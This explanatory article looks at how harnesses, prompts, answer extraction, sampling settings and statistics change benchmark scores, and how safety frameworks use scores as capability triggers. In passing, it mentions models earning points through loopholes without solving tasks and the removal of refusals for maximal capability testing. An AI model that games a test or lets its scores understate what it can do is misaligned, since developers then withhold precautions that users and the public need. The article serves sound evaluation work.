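# Why one AI model gets different scores on different leaderboards, and what safety thresholds should assume

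## What a benchmark score measures and how a safety framework uses it

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of AI, ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on its puzzle-game test ARC-AGI-3 in two setups. The model scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The evaluator is whoever runs it on a model, which may be the company that built the model, an independent organisation, a government body or the keeper of a public leaderboard. Researchers and customers use the resulting percentages to compare models, and several AI developers also use them to decide when a model is capable enough to need stronger precautions against misuse. Both uses are difficult because the percentage depends on the evaluator's many choices, together called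 the configuration, as well as on the model.

In the ARC-AGI-3 case, the choice concerned what the model could remember over a game's many turns. Under what ARC Prize calls its Standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it had chosen to write down. Under the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's interface preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so the model could reuse earlier work. (Strictly, a harness is the code that poses the tasks, collects the outputs and scores them. ARC Prize's term also covers the scaffold, the software that supplies a model's tools, instructions, memory and loop of steps.) The two headline runs also used different settings for reasoning effort, which control how much a model thinks before it answers, but that explains little of the gap. With the adapter, the model scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 96.7%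 with reasoning effort set to "none".

### From one question to a percentage

GPQA-Diamond is a much simpler benchmark than ARC-AGI-3. It has 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, uses it to show how many decisions are involved in getting from a question to a published score.

Evaluators all use the same question and four options, but they write different instructions around them. Epoch AI compared four code libraries used for this benchmark and found four different templates. One ends with an instruction to think step by step, and another requires the letter on the last line in a set format. Some add a system message, a standing instruction that precedes the question.

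The evaluator then chooses the sampling settings, which control how the model generates text. Temperature controls how random the word choice is, and its defaults in those four libraries range from 0 to 1. The evaluator also sets the reasoning effort and a limit on output length. If the limit is too low, the model may be cut off before it reaches an answer.

The evaluator then has to reach the model, usually over the internet. A dozen companies may host a model with freely downloadable weights, and some of them return errors or cut answers short. Evaluators differ on whether a failed request counts as a wrong answer. For its own published results, Epoch AI normally repeats the run until the errors are gone. ARC Prize is stricter and counts tasks a model did not complete as incorrect, according to the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

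GPQA-Diamond doesn't require tools, but benchmarks that involve repairing software do, so the evaluator must also choose a scaffold and a computing environment. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, by up to 11%.

Suppose the model returns four paragraphs of chemistry and concludes that the answer is C. A short program finds the letter in the text, a step called answer extraction, and compares it with the key. If the program expects "Answer: C" and the model phrases its answer differently, a strict rule gives no credit. Epoch AI has seen models score below the 25% expected from blind guessing only because answer extraction failed.

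After scoring an answer as one or zero, the evaluator still has to decide how many times to ask the question and how to combine the attempts. Epoch AI runs most models through GPQA-Diamond 16 times and averages the results, while ARC Prize uses a single run. Another evaluator might report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is never lower than the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Finally, someone chooses which result goes in the table and whether to include a margin of error.

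*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) says that "the published number records the model and elides the rest." Evaluators also have no settled configuration to use as a default. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance, the US standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge."

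### Kinds of leaderboard

Developers usually publish their own benchmark scores when they release a model. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, using a configuration it had chosen. Readers then compared that score with scores from other sources. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely published comparison, which TNW had also used, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the adapter, while Sol's came from the standard harness. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase over Sol.

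Independent evaluators avoid that mismatch by running many models under one setup. Epoch AI uses a common software framework, leaves each model at its default temperature, uses no system message, and publishes logs of most runs so that outsiders can see how it scored each answer. Its site also shows results from other leaderboards, so readers still have to check where each score came from.

Other leaderboards accept submissions. Teams enter their own software-repair agents on the SWE-bench leaderboard, and each entry combines a model and a scaffold (*Coding Agents Have Converged*, 2026). A team can move up by rewriting the scaffold without changing the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* works similarly, and most of its scores are reported by the teams and not checked by ARC Prize. ARC Prize keeps a separate leaderboard for runs it has verified, so "ARC Prize score" could refer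 to either one.

An evaluator's own results table can omit the harness, even when the harness affects which model ranks first. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, without naming the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the reverse order under the standard harness, with 81.2% for Fable 5.2, the best result in that setup, and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

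*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes automatically flagging cases where one model's scores on the same benchmark differ by more than 5% of the scale, whether the scores come from two organisations or from two setups at one organisation. The 37-point gap for GPT-6 Astra is more than seven times that limit.

### From a capability threshold to precautions

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for managing severe risks from its most advanced models. It needs to state in advance when the developer will act. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the options. The developer could act when the computing power used for training passes a set amount, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. It could also act when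 the estimated probability and scale of harm pass a limit. This is closest to what people care about, but reliable estimates do not yet exist. As a compromise, most frameworks use a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must take stronger precautions.

A capability threshold is usually a written description of what a model could do, such as significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. No benchmark measures this directly. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes an approach in which experts identify what stops such people today, for example a lack of laboratory skill, and the developer tests whether the model would make up for it. The developer also needs a trigger score, the test result at which the developer, following its framework, acts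 as if the model may have reached the capability threshold. (OpenAI calls this an "indicative threshold" and Google DeepMind an "alert threshold".) Human expert performance is a common reference point. If a novice working with the model still does much worse than an expert on the key tasks, the developer can argue that the obstacle remains.

Frameworks differ in what they require after a high score. Some require the developer to have certain safeguards or security measures in place. Others require the developer to then assess the risk that remains with safeguards on. A developer may also run a more realistic and much more expensive test, such as a trial in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous work, some with the model and some without.

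A score can mislead a developer in two ways. In a miss, a model has the dangerous ability but scores below the trigger, so the developer releases it without the precautions it needs. In a false alarm, a model passes the trigger without having the ability, and the developer delays its release or restricts its users unnecessarily. A clumsy prompt, a short output limit or the model's refusal to discuss pathogens will lower the score and make a miss more likely. Leaked test questions in the training data raise the score, as do loopholes that let a model earn points without solving the task.

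ARC-AGI-3 does not test a dangerous ability, but its scores show how large the problem could be. If a weapons-related test behaved the same way and a score of 80% triggered safeguards, the 62.7% reported with the standard harness would not trigger them, but the 99.9% reported with the adapter would. A malicious user would have the same model in either case and could probably use the adapter too, since TNW notes that it relies on documented features open to any software developer.

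Frontier Model Forum says developers may choose to send too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse than doing extra tests. That is a good argument when a trigger leads only to another test, but it gets weaker as the consequences grow. False alarms do real harm if they cause months of delay or lead to safeguards that turn away legitimate biologists, so how sensitive a trigger should be depends on what happens when a model reaches it.

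### Comparing models and bounding a capability

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Epoch AI similarly advises that, in tests of agents, a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but assessing frontier capability requires the leading commercial products.

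The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine governments and the European Union, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators always score outputs by the same criteria. Whether they should also generate those outputs with identical prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn, because results from a prompt that suits a model badly are weak evidence of what the model could do with a good one.

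For a ranking, the differences between models have to be right. If a plain setup took 20 points off every model, the order would survive intact. A safety threshold depends on the level, and the same setup would leave every one of those models 20 points too low against the trigger. So a score can be perfectly fair as a comparison and useless as a reason to withhold precautions. (The opposite failure is the 99.9% against 7.8%, where a strong measurement of one model made a bad comparison with another.)

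A plain setup lowers some models' scores more than others. By Faisal's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra drops from 100% with the adapter to 70.3% with the standard harness, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon drops from 97.5% to 49.8%. A ranking produced under one set of equal conditions therefore may not hold under another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing the same models across several scaffolds when the aim is to judge the models themselves. If the aim is to judge one deployed product, its scaffold is part of what is being tested.

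Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. It may involve better prompts, more tools, more computing or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a determined user could draw out. It can be wide even when the evaluator is competent and isn't seeking a low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes such a case with GPT-5.6 Sol. The low official scores puzzled the company because the model had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled its score. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

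Leaving aside cheating and leaked answers, a benchmark score is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that scores 62.7% in one setup could still score 99.9% in another. To claim an upper bound, an evaluator has to argue that no realistic adversary would do better, and the strength of that argument depends on how hard the evaluator tried to get the model's best performance. The Frontier Model Forum describes "maximal capability evaluations" for this purpose. Testers imitate particular attackers, with the money and skill those attackers would have, and often use a version of the model with its refusals largely removed, because real attackers can get around refusals.

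Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score may end up measuring how well the prompts fit those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and most consequential elicitation mistakes, and advises evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report results on another set they have not looked at.

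An estimate of a model's maximum capability also goes out of date, because people keep finding better prompts and tools after the model's release. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests building in room for improvement, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that time would have been about 20 days. ARC Prize dates the model's 7.78% score to 9 July 2026, and OpenAI published the settings that tripled it on 29 July.

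## Prompts, answer extraction and scoring rules

The settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed what the model did during the test. A score can also move by tens of points when the same answers are marked differently. Most of the evidence for this comes from multiple-choice questions, which look like the easiest kind to mark.

### Two ways to score a multiple-choice question

In generation scoring, the model writes a reply to the question and its labelled options, and a program extracts the letter of the chosen option, as in the GPQA-Diamond example above. This is close to how people use chat models. The model can also reason before answering if the output limit leaves room.

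Likelihood scoring does without the reply. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the evaluator can check how probable each option is as a continuation of the prompt. In one version the prompt lists the options, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the position where the answer should come. In another version the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator scores the full text of each option. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, uses the average log-probability of the option's n tokens:

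score = (1/n) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token n)]

Each probability is conditional on the question and the earlier tokens, and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Without the division by n, longer options would tend to score lower because every extra token adds a negative number.

Likelihood scoring always produces an answer, even from a model that does not follow formatting instructions, and it is the default in widely used evaluation code. But a common phrase can score higher than a correct but unusual one, and the model cannot reason before answering.

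Neither generation nor likelihood scoring consistently gives lower scores. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and compared the two methods on two of the benchmarks. On one of these, RedSage-Bench, Google's Gemma-4 scored 45.7% with generation and 86.6% with likelihood. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% with generation and 59.2% with likelihood, and Meta's Llama-3.3 scored about the same with both. So an evaluator can't convert one kind of score into the other with a fixed correction.

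### Finding the answer in the text

Suppose the correct option is C and the model writes, "A catalyst lowers the energy barrier, so the answer is C." A strict extractor that accepts only "Answer:" followed by a letter finds no match and gives no credit. A lenient extractor that takes the last standalone capital letter finds C and gives full credit. But a lenient extractor that takes the first standalone capital letter would pick up the "A" in "A catalyst" and mark the answer wrong.

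The cleanest way to measure this effect is to rescore a model's saved outputs under another rule, because the outputs stay the same. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B's answers to the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark. The model scored 90.37% when the rule took the last number in each answer and 87.87% when it took the number after a set marker. A looser rule, which matched phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, gave 54.59% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

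RedSage-Bench comes with three extraction rules and doesn't say which is official. Berriche and colleagues applied all three to the same saved outputs:

| Model | Whole output must match (%) | Output must start with the answer (%) | Pattern search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| RedSage-Qwen3-8B | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
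| Primus-Merged-8B | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |

Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, usually gave the correct letter but then continued in prose, which the first rule does not allow. None of the rules worked for GPT-OSS. After the auditors changed the prompt, the output limit and the marking, it scored between 80% and 90% on every part of the benchmark.

The evaluator also needs a rule for outputs with no readable answer. In another task in the audit, models had to match a software vulnerability to its underlying type of weakness. Gemma-4 gave readable answers to two of 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark's code leaves unreadable answers out of the total, so it reported a score of 100%. Counting unreadable answers as wrong gives 0.2%. With the setup repaired, the model scored 70.9%.

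Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap than Verma's in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, for one model on one set of civics questions from Taiwan's national examinations. The model scored 20.8% under one protocol and 93.9% under another. In the first, they sent the bare question and searched the reply for a letter. In the second, they told the model to put its final letter in a box, using a typesetting command, and read only the box. Since the prompt and the extractor changed together, the 73-point gap can't be attributed to extraction alone. Without instructions, the model kept generating text after its answer, and the program once extracted a "W", which was not an option.

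Another case from the same project isolates the cause better. The team's first system message illustrated the answer format with 甲, a character that Taiwanese exams use much as English ones use "A". Mistral-Large, a model with 675 billion parameters, copied the example and answered in 甲, 乙, 丙 and 丁. The extractor was designed to read Latin letters, and the model came last with 58.2%. The team calculated that converting the characters to letters would have raised its score to 83.4%. When they rewrote the prompt and ran the test again, the model scored 83.9% and came first among those tested so far. So nearly all of the loss came from answer extraction. With the same flawed prompt, Qwen3.8-27B lost only 17 answers out of 60,389.

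Mixing strict and lenient rules can make a ranking worse. Until 14 October 2026, the project's public leaderboard scored the boxed answer when a model supplied one and searched the rest of the text when it didn't. This applied the strict rule to models that followed the instruction to use the box and the lenient rule to those that didn't. A model that used the box on 6% of exam questions ranked two places above one that used it on 95%. When Huang and colleagues applied the strict rule to every model, 185 of the 215 published scores changed, 49 of them by more than ten points. The leaderboard now shows the lenient score next to the strict one.

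### Using a second model as the marker

A person or a language model can easily find the answer in "so the answer is C". Many evaluators therefore give a second model, called a judge, the question, the correct answer and the first model's output, and ask it whether the output's answer matches the correct one.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested whether having a judge score written answers makes results less sensitive to prompt wording than likelihood scoring does. They used 12 prompt templates, seven models and six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, Gemma-2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% under likelihood scoring depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With written answers and a judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became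 much more consistent, with the average correlation between rankings from different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order every time.

They conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of marking. The multiple-choice results can't quite show that, because the comparison switched from likelihood scoring to generated answers at the same time as it switched from a fixed rule to a judge. Their results on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, suggest that a judge isn't always necessary, since the rule-based marker there accepts equivalent expressions and its scores were about as stable as the judge's.

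Some sensitivity to prompt wording remained after careful marking. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science benchmark, under all 12 templates. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. Prompt wording seems to matter more when a model is close to the limit of what it knows, where safety evaluators would often be testing.

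Judges also make mistakes, though apparently few on short factual answers. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, as their judge. To check for bias, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-mark 437,508 outputs from the other nine models, and the two judges agreed on 99.6% of them. They also had people check 120 outputs chosen because they were hard to read, and GPT-5.4 had marked 113 of those correctly. Its errors included giving credit to models that never settled on an answer.

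A judge's reply can be unreadable too. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditKIT, an evaluation library that records an unreadable reply as an error and leaves it out of the average, so the model doesn't get a zero for the judge's failure. AuditKIT can also rescore saved outputs under a new rule without running the model again.

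### The fragility grid

In August 2026 Parupudi published the most systematic test so far of how these choices affect a ranking. The test used twelve open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. Each model answered the same 3,679 four-option questions, taken from four well-known benchmarks, under each of 26 configurations, a set Parupudi calls the fragility grid.

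Of the 26 configurations, 24 use generation scoring. They combine four prompt formats with six orders of the options. Three formats label the options "A.", "(A)" or "1.", and the fourth uses "A)" with a longer instruction to pick the single best choice. The other two configurations use likelihood scoring, leave the options out of the prompt, and differ slightly from each other in their lead-ins. The models always generated their most probable next token, so random variation in the text did not affect the scores.

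Google's gemma4-31b ranked first of the 12 models in the reference configuration, which uses plain letters, the original option order and generation scoring. Its score still ranged from 31% to 89% depending on the configuration, so even a strong model's score can vary widely. The models mixtral-8x7b and llama3.1-8b, which ranked 11th and 10th, had the narrowest ranges, both under 19 points.

Four models came first in at least one configuration, but two of them did so only narrowly. Gemma4-31b won 16 configurations, with a median lead of 181.5 questions, and Qwen3-14b won eight, with a median lead of 98.5. Llama3.3-70b won one of the two likelihood configurations by one question, and mixtral-8x7b won the other by three. When Parupudi left out TruthfulQA, one of the four benchmarks, mixtral-8x7b no longer came first.

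Parupudi changed one choice at a time to find out which mattered most, and counted the questions each model got right under every version. The models averaged 75% in the reference configuration. On average, they answered 60% of questions correctly under all six option orders, 40% under all four prompt formats, and 31% under generation scoring and both likelihood configurations. Scoring method caused the largest drop for nine of the 12 models, even though it had the fewest versions and so the fewest chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

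These figures count individual questions, and a model's total score can stay steady while its answers to some questions change. Option order hardly affected Gemma4-31b's overall score, but label style affected it a great deal. With plain letters, the model scored between 87.3% and 88.6% across all six option orders. It scored about 82% with letters in parentheses, about 75% with the longer instruction, and never above about 60% with digits.

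Parupudi also argues that the order of neighbouring models on the leaderboard depends almost entirely on fragile questions, meaning those a model gets right in some configurations and wrong in others. On the questions where neither model's result changed across all 26 configurations, neighbouring models had equal or almost equal scores. This is weak evidence against leaderboards because the test is very demanding. One faulty configuration can disqualify most of the benchmark, and only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 questions were left for each pair.

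### Are the configurations equally defensible?

Parupudi calls the 26 configurations "equally defensible" because each appears in published evaluations, but a common method can still fail on a particular model.

Verma reports that Qwen3-14B answered 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, in four setups. Two used generation scoring and gave 77.20% and 75.20%. The other two used likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities of the answer letters. This gave 75.80% with a plain text prompt, but 21.10% when the question was in a chat template, the formatting that marks whose turn it is in a conversation. Guessing would be expected to give 25%.

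The scorer looked for the answer letter at the first position of the reply. In a chat, a model may begin with a phrase such as "The correct answer", so the probability that it starts with "C" instead of "The" is a poor guide to whether it would go on to choose C. The 21.10% is therefore an error, and averaging it with the other scores or reporting it as the bottom of a range would carry the error into the result. The two-point difference among the three sound setups is legitimate. The effect of the fault also depends on the model. Verma compared the same two kinds of scoring and found a gap of 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points on Mistral-7B.

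Parts of the fragility grid look like errors of this kind. Its likelihood configurations leave the answer options out of the prompt, yet many exam questions begin "Which of the following", which makes little sense without them. Gemma4-31b fell to ninth and tenth place in the two likelihood runs. Its lowest score, 31%, probably comes from one of them, since it scored at least 41% with every prompt format in the original option order. In the audit, however, likelihood scoring raised the same model's score on RedSage-Bench by 41 points. The method can therefore suit this model, and its low scores in the grid are more likely due to the details of the grid's version than to the model's knowledge.

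The digit format is suspect too. The best model scored 63% with digits and 89% with plain letters, and missed answers are a simpler explanation for the gap than a loss of knowledge about science and history. The grid allowed only eight tokens of output and counted anything unreadable as wrong, so a model that began by restating the question would get no credit. The letter rule could also misread answers, because it converts the output to capitals first and could take the ordinary word "a" for the answer A. Parupudi saved counts of unreadable answers but leaves separating them from wrong answers to future work.

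This matters for the claim that choosing a harness means choosing a winner. Without the two likelihood configurations, only gemma4-31b and qwen3-14b come first. If the digit format also turned out to be faulty, gemma4-31b would win 16 of the remaining 18 configurations, and qwen3-14b would win the other two by 10 and 22 questions. The grid shows that honest evaluators using published methods can get very different results, but not that all of those results are equally good evidence about the models.

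An evaluator can usually detect such errors with little effort. Warning signs include a capable model scoring near or below chance and a large share of unreadable answers, especially if other models don't have the same problem. Reading a few dozen outputs by hand will often show whether there is an error.

Even when answers are marked correctly, scores can differ because evaluators choose to measure different things. In one task in the cybersecurity audit, the model has to name the hacking group behind an attack. Llama-3.3 named the exact group in 22 of 50 cases, or 44%, but the same answers score 70% under the benchmark's rule that also gives credit for closely related groups. Either rule is reasonable if the evaluator states it. Whether to penalize formatting errors also depends on the purpose of the test. A strict extractor is useful for testing a model as part of an automated system,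 where failing to follow an answer format is a real flaw, but not for testing dangerous knowledge, because a malicious user can read the answer in any format.

Evaluators often start the prompt with a few solved questions, and the effect of their order is harder to classify. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders and got MMLU scores from 35.8% to 69.8%. None of the orders is wrong in itself, but the published figures don't separate wrong answers from answers the scorer couldn't read, so part of the gap may again come from the scoring.

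Benchmark authors often leave these decisions to whoever runs the test. Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings for each of eight benchmarks. In 44 of the 72 cases, the documentation either didn't give the setting or contradicted the released code. After they applied one consistent setup, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

### From small open models to frontier models

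Most of these experiments used small or medium-sized open-weight models, partly because likelihood scoring needs token probabilities that companies often withhold. Berriche and colleagues couldn't use it on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 for that reason. Parupudi doesn't claim that the effects are as large in frontier models, and there are good reasons to expect them to be smaller. The most damaging choice in the grid was the scoring method, which evaluators often can't vary for frontier models. Frontier models also follow formatting instructions well. GPT-5.4's and Sonnet 4.6's scores changed by less than one point across the three RedSage-Bench rules, while Primus-Merged's changed by 80.

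The audit's results on the CyberMetric benchmark show the same contrast. The prompt ends by asking for an answer in the format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Gemma-4 mostly repeated the X and scored 4.0%, and Foundation-Sec, a small cybersecurity model, returned almost nothing and scored 1.0%. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 replaced the X with a letter and scored 96.0% and 96.8%. Size alone does not ensure that a model handles the format correctly, as Mistral-Large showed with its 675 billion parameters.

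Better models don't remove the problem altogether. On the audit's 100 computer security questions from MMLU, the consistent setup raised GPT-5.4's score from 74% to 87% and Sonnet 4.6's from 70% to 90%. The exact gains are uncertain because the set is small and several settings changed at once, but gaps like these would matter for a model near a trigger score.

Scoring can also fail in a new way with reasoning models, because they write out their thinking before they answer. RedSage-Bench stops a model at the first line break, which suits a one-letter reply. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while still thinking, so the benchmark cut it off before it answered, and it scored 0%. Without that stop, it scored 85.9%.

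Some faults in a test's setup produce low scores however capable the model is. SecEval, another cybersecurity benchmark in the audit, limits replies to five tokens, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The benchmark's code saved the error messages as if they were answers, searched them for the letters A to D, and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. To a developer using this test to decide on precautions, the first score would have looked like strong evidence that none were needed.

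## Sampling settings, repeated attempts and model hosting

GPT-5.4 failed SecEval because its host rejected the benchmark's five-token limit. A low limit that the host accepts can lower a score just as much.

### Output limits, reasoning effort and temperature

Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the GSM8K mathematics problems repeatedly, changing only the maximum length of an answer. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. The limit cut off every answer at eight tokens, 59% at 256 and 0.2% at 1,024. In a second series of runs, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens left the score at about 93% and increased the average answer only from 290 to 293 tokens. A generous limit therefore takes little extra computation on this benchmark, and evaluators can tell from the share of answers cut off whether the limit is high enough.

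Models that reason before answering need a much higher token limit. With its thinking mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all of them on reasoning and scored 8.4%. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b needs a limit above 32,000 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, according to Epoch AI. Giving every model the same low limit will lower the scores of those that reason longest.

Developers offer reasoning effort as a few named levels or as a token budget. Higher effort uses more of the output limit, but the effect on the score can be small, as in GPT-6 Astra's adapter runs on ARC-AGI-3.

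Temperature affects the choice of each token. A model gives every possible next token a raw score z, and the software turns these scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, those probabilities become 69% and 31% at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the more likely one.

Many evaluators set the temperature to 0 to get repeatable results, but this can change the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with true-or-false questions. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions. At a temperature of 1, it will average 67%. At 0, it will score 75% with the same knowledge, because its chance was above one half on 75% of the questions and it will get all of those right.

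Setting the temperature to 0 can also lower a model's score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, with ten runs per configuration. In a minimal scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0. Devstral-2 solved about 64% at both its recommended temperature and 0, but its recommended temperature is only 0.2, so the change in temperature was much smaller. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on model training, Lambert says that reasoning models need a temperature above 0 to get their best scores. In the instructions published with its Qwen models, Alibaba tells users not to set the temperature to 0.

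### Averages, pass@k and majority voting

When a model attempts each task several times, the simplest way to combine the results into one score is to average them. A model that solves a task in 3 of 10 attempts gets 0.3 for that task, which estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds (pass@1). More attempts make this estimate less variable but don't raise or lower it on average.

Pass@k rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so pass@5 is 83%.

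In practice the evaluator doesn't know the true chance. Putting the observed success rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives results that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out. The paper's alternative, now the standard one, is to run the task n times, where n is at least k, and count the c successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, there are 252 groups of five, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 92%. That is above 83% because three successes in ten is one of several results that a 30% chance can produce. The estimator averages exactly 83% over all those results, while the simpler formula averages 76%. The evaluator then averages the estimates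 across all tasks.

A model's pass@1 on a benchmark is not enough to calculate its pass@5, because some tasks are harder than others. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4% in the scaffold used for its training. Its pass@5 would have been 88% if it had the same chance of solving every task, but it was actually 52.9%. The model solved some tasks nearly every time and others never, so retrying helped only with the tasks in between. It succeeded in all five attempts on an estimated 15.5% of tasks.

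Majority voting, described in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), samples several lines of reasoning and keeps the most common final answer. If a model is right only 30% of the time but its mistakes are spread over many different answers, the right answer will still win most large votes. But if 40% of its attempts make the same mistake, that mistake will usually win instead, and the voted answer will almost always be wrong even though single attempts are sometimes right.

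For a safety test, the choice between pass@k and a majority vote depends on whether the user could recognize a success. An attacker can see whether an exploit worked, so pass@k fairly describes what they could achieve by retrying. Someone who can't tell a correct laboratory protocol from a wrong one gains much less from five of them, and a majority vote may be the best they can do.

### How precise a score is

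Even a perfectly run test is imprecise if it has few questions. When each answer is right or wrong and the questions are independent, the standard error of a score p on n questions is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 71% to 83%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many questions.

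The formula understates the standard error when questions come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several of its questions. Miller calculated a standard error for an Anthropic model of 0.44 points without allowing for this grouping and 1.34 points after allowing for it.

The 3 points for GPQA-Diamond combine two kinds of uncertainty, which Miller separates as follows:

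variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n

The variance between questions comes from some questions suiting the model better than others, so a different set of 198 questions would have given a different score. The variance within a question comes from the model getting the same question right in one run and wrong in the next. Asking each question K times divides the variance within questions by K but does not change the variance between them. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds.

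Evaluators who use the same 198 questions share the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. If the questions happen to be easy for a model, all of their scores for it will be too high, but the differences between those scores will not change. Only the variation between runs can make identical setups disagree. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines benchmark accuracy as how well a model does on the fixed questions, and generalized accuracy as how well it would do on all questions of that kind. The paper's comparison of models on GPQA-Diamond, summarized in NIST's *New Report*, shows that the ordinary standard error is too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

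Lambert reports a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, from three runs each of 14 models, compared with 0.22 on the much larger MMLU. If a model scoring 77% varies by about 1.5 points between runs, the choice of questions accounts for about 2.6 points of the 3-point standard error, because the two sources combine by adding their variances. Two evaluators who each ran the same configuration once would typically differ by about 2 points, and by more than 4 only about one time in twenty.

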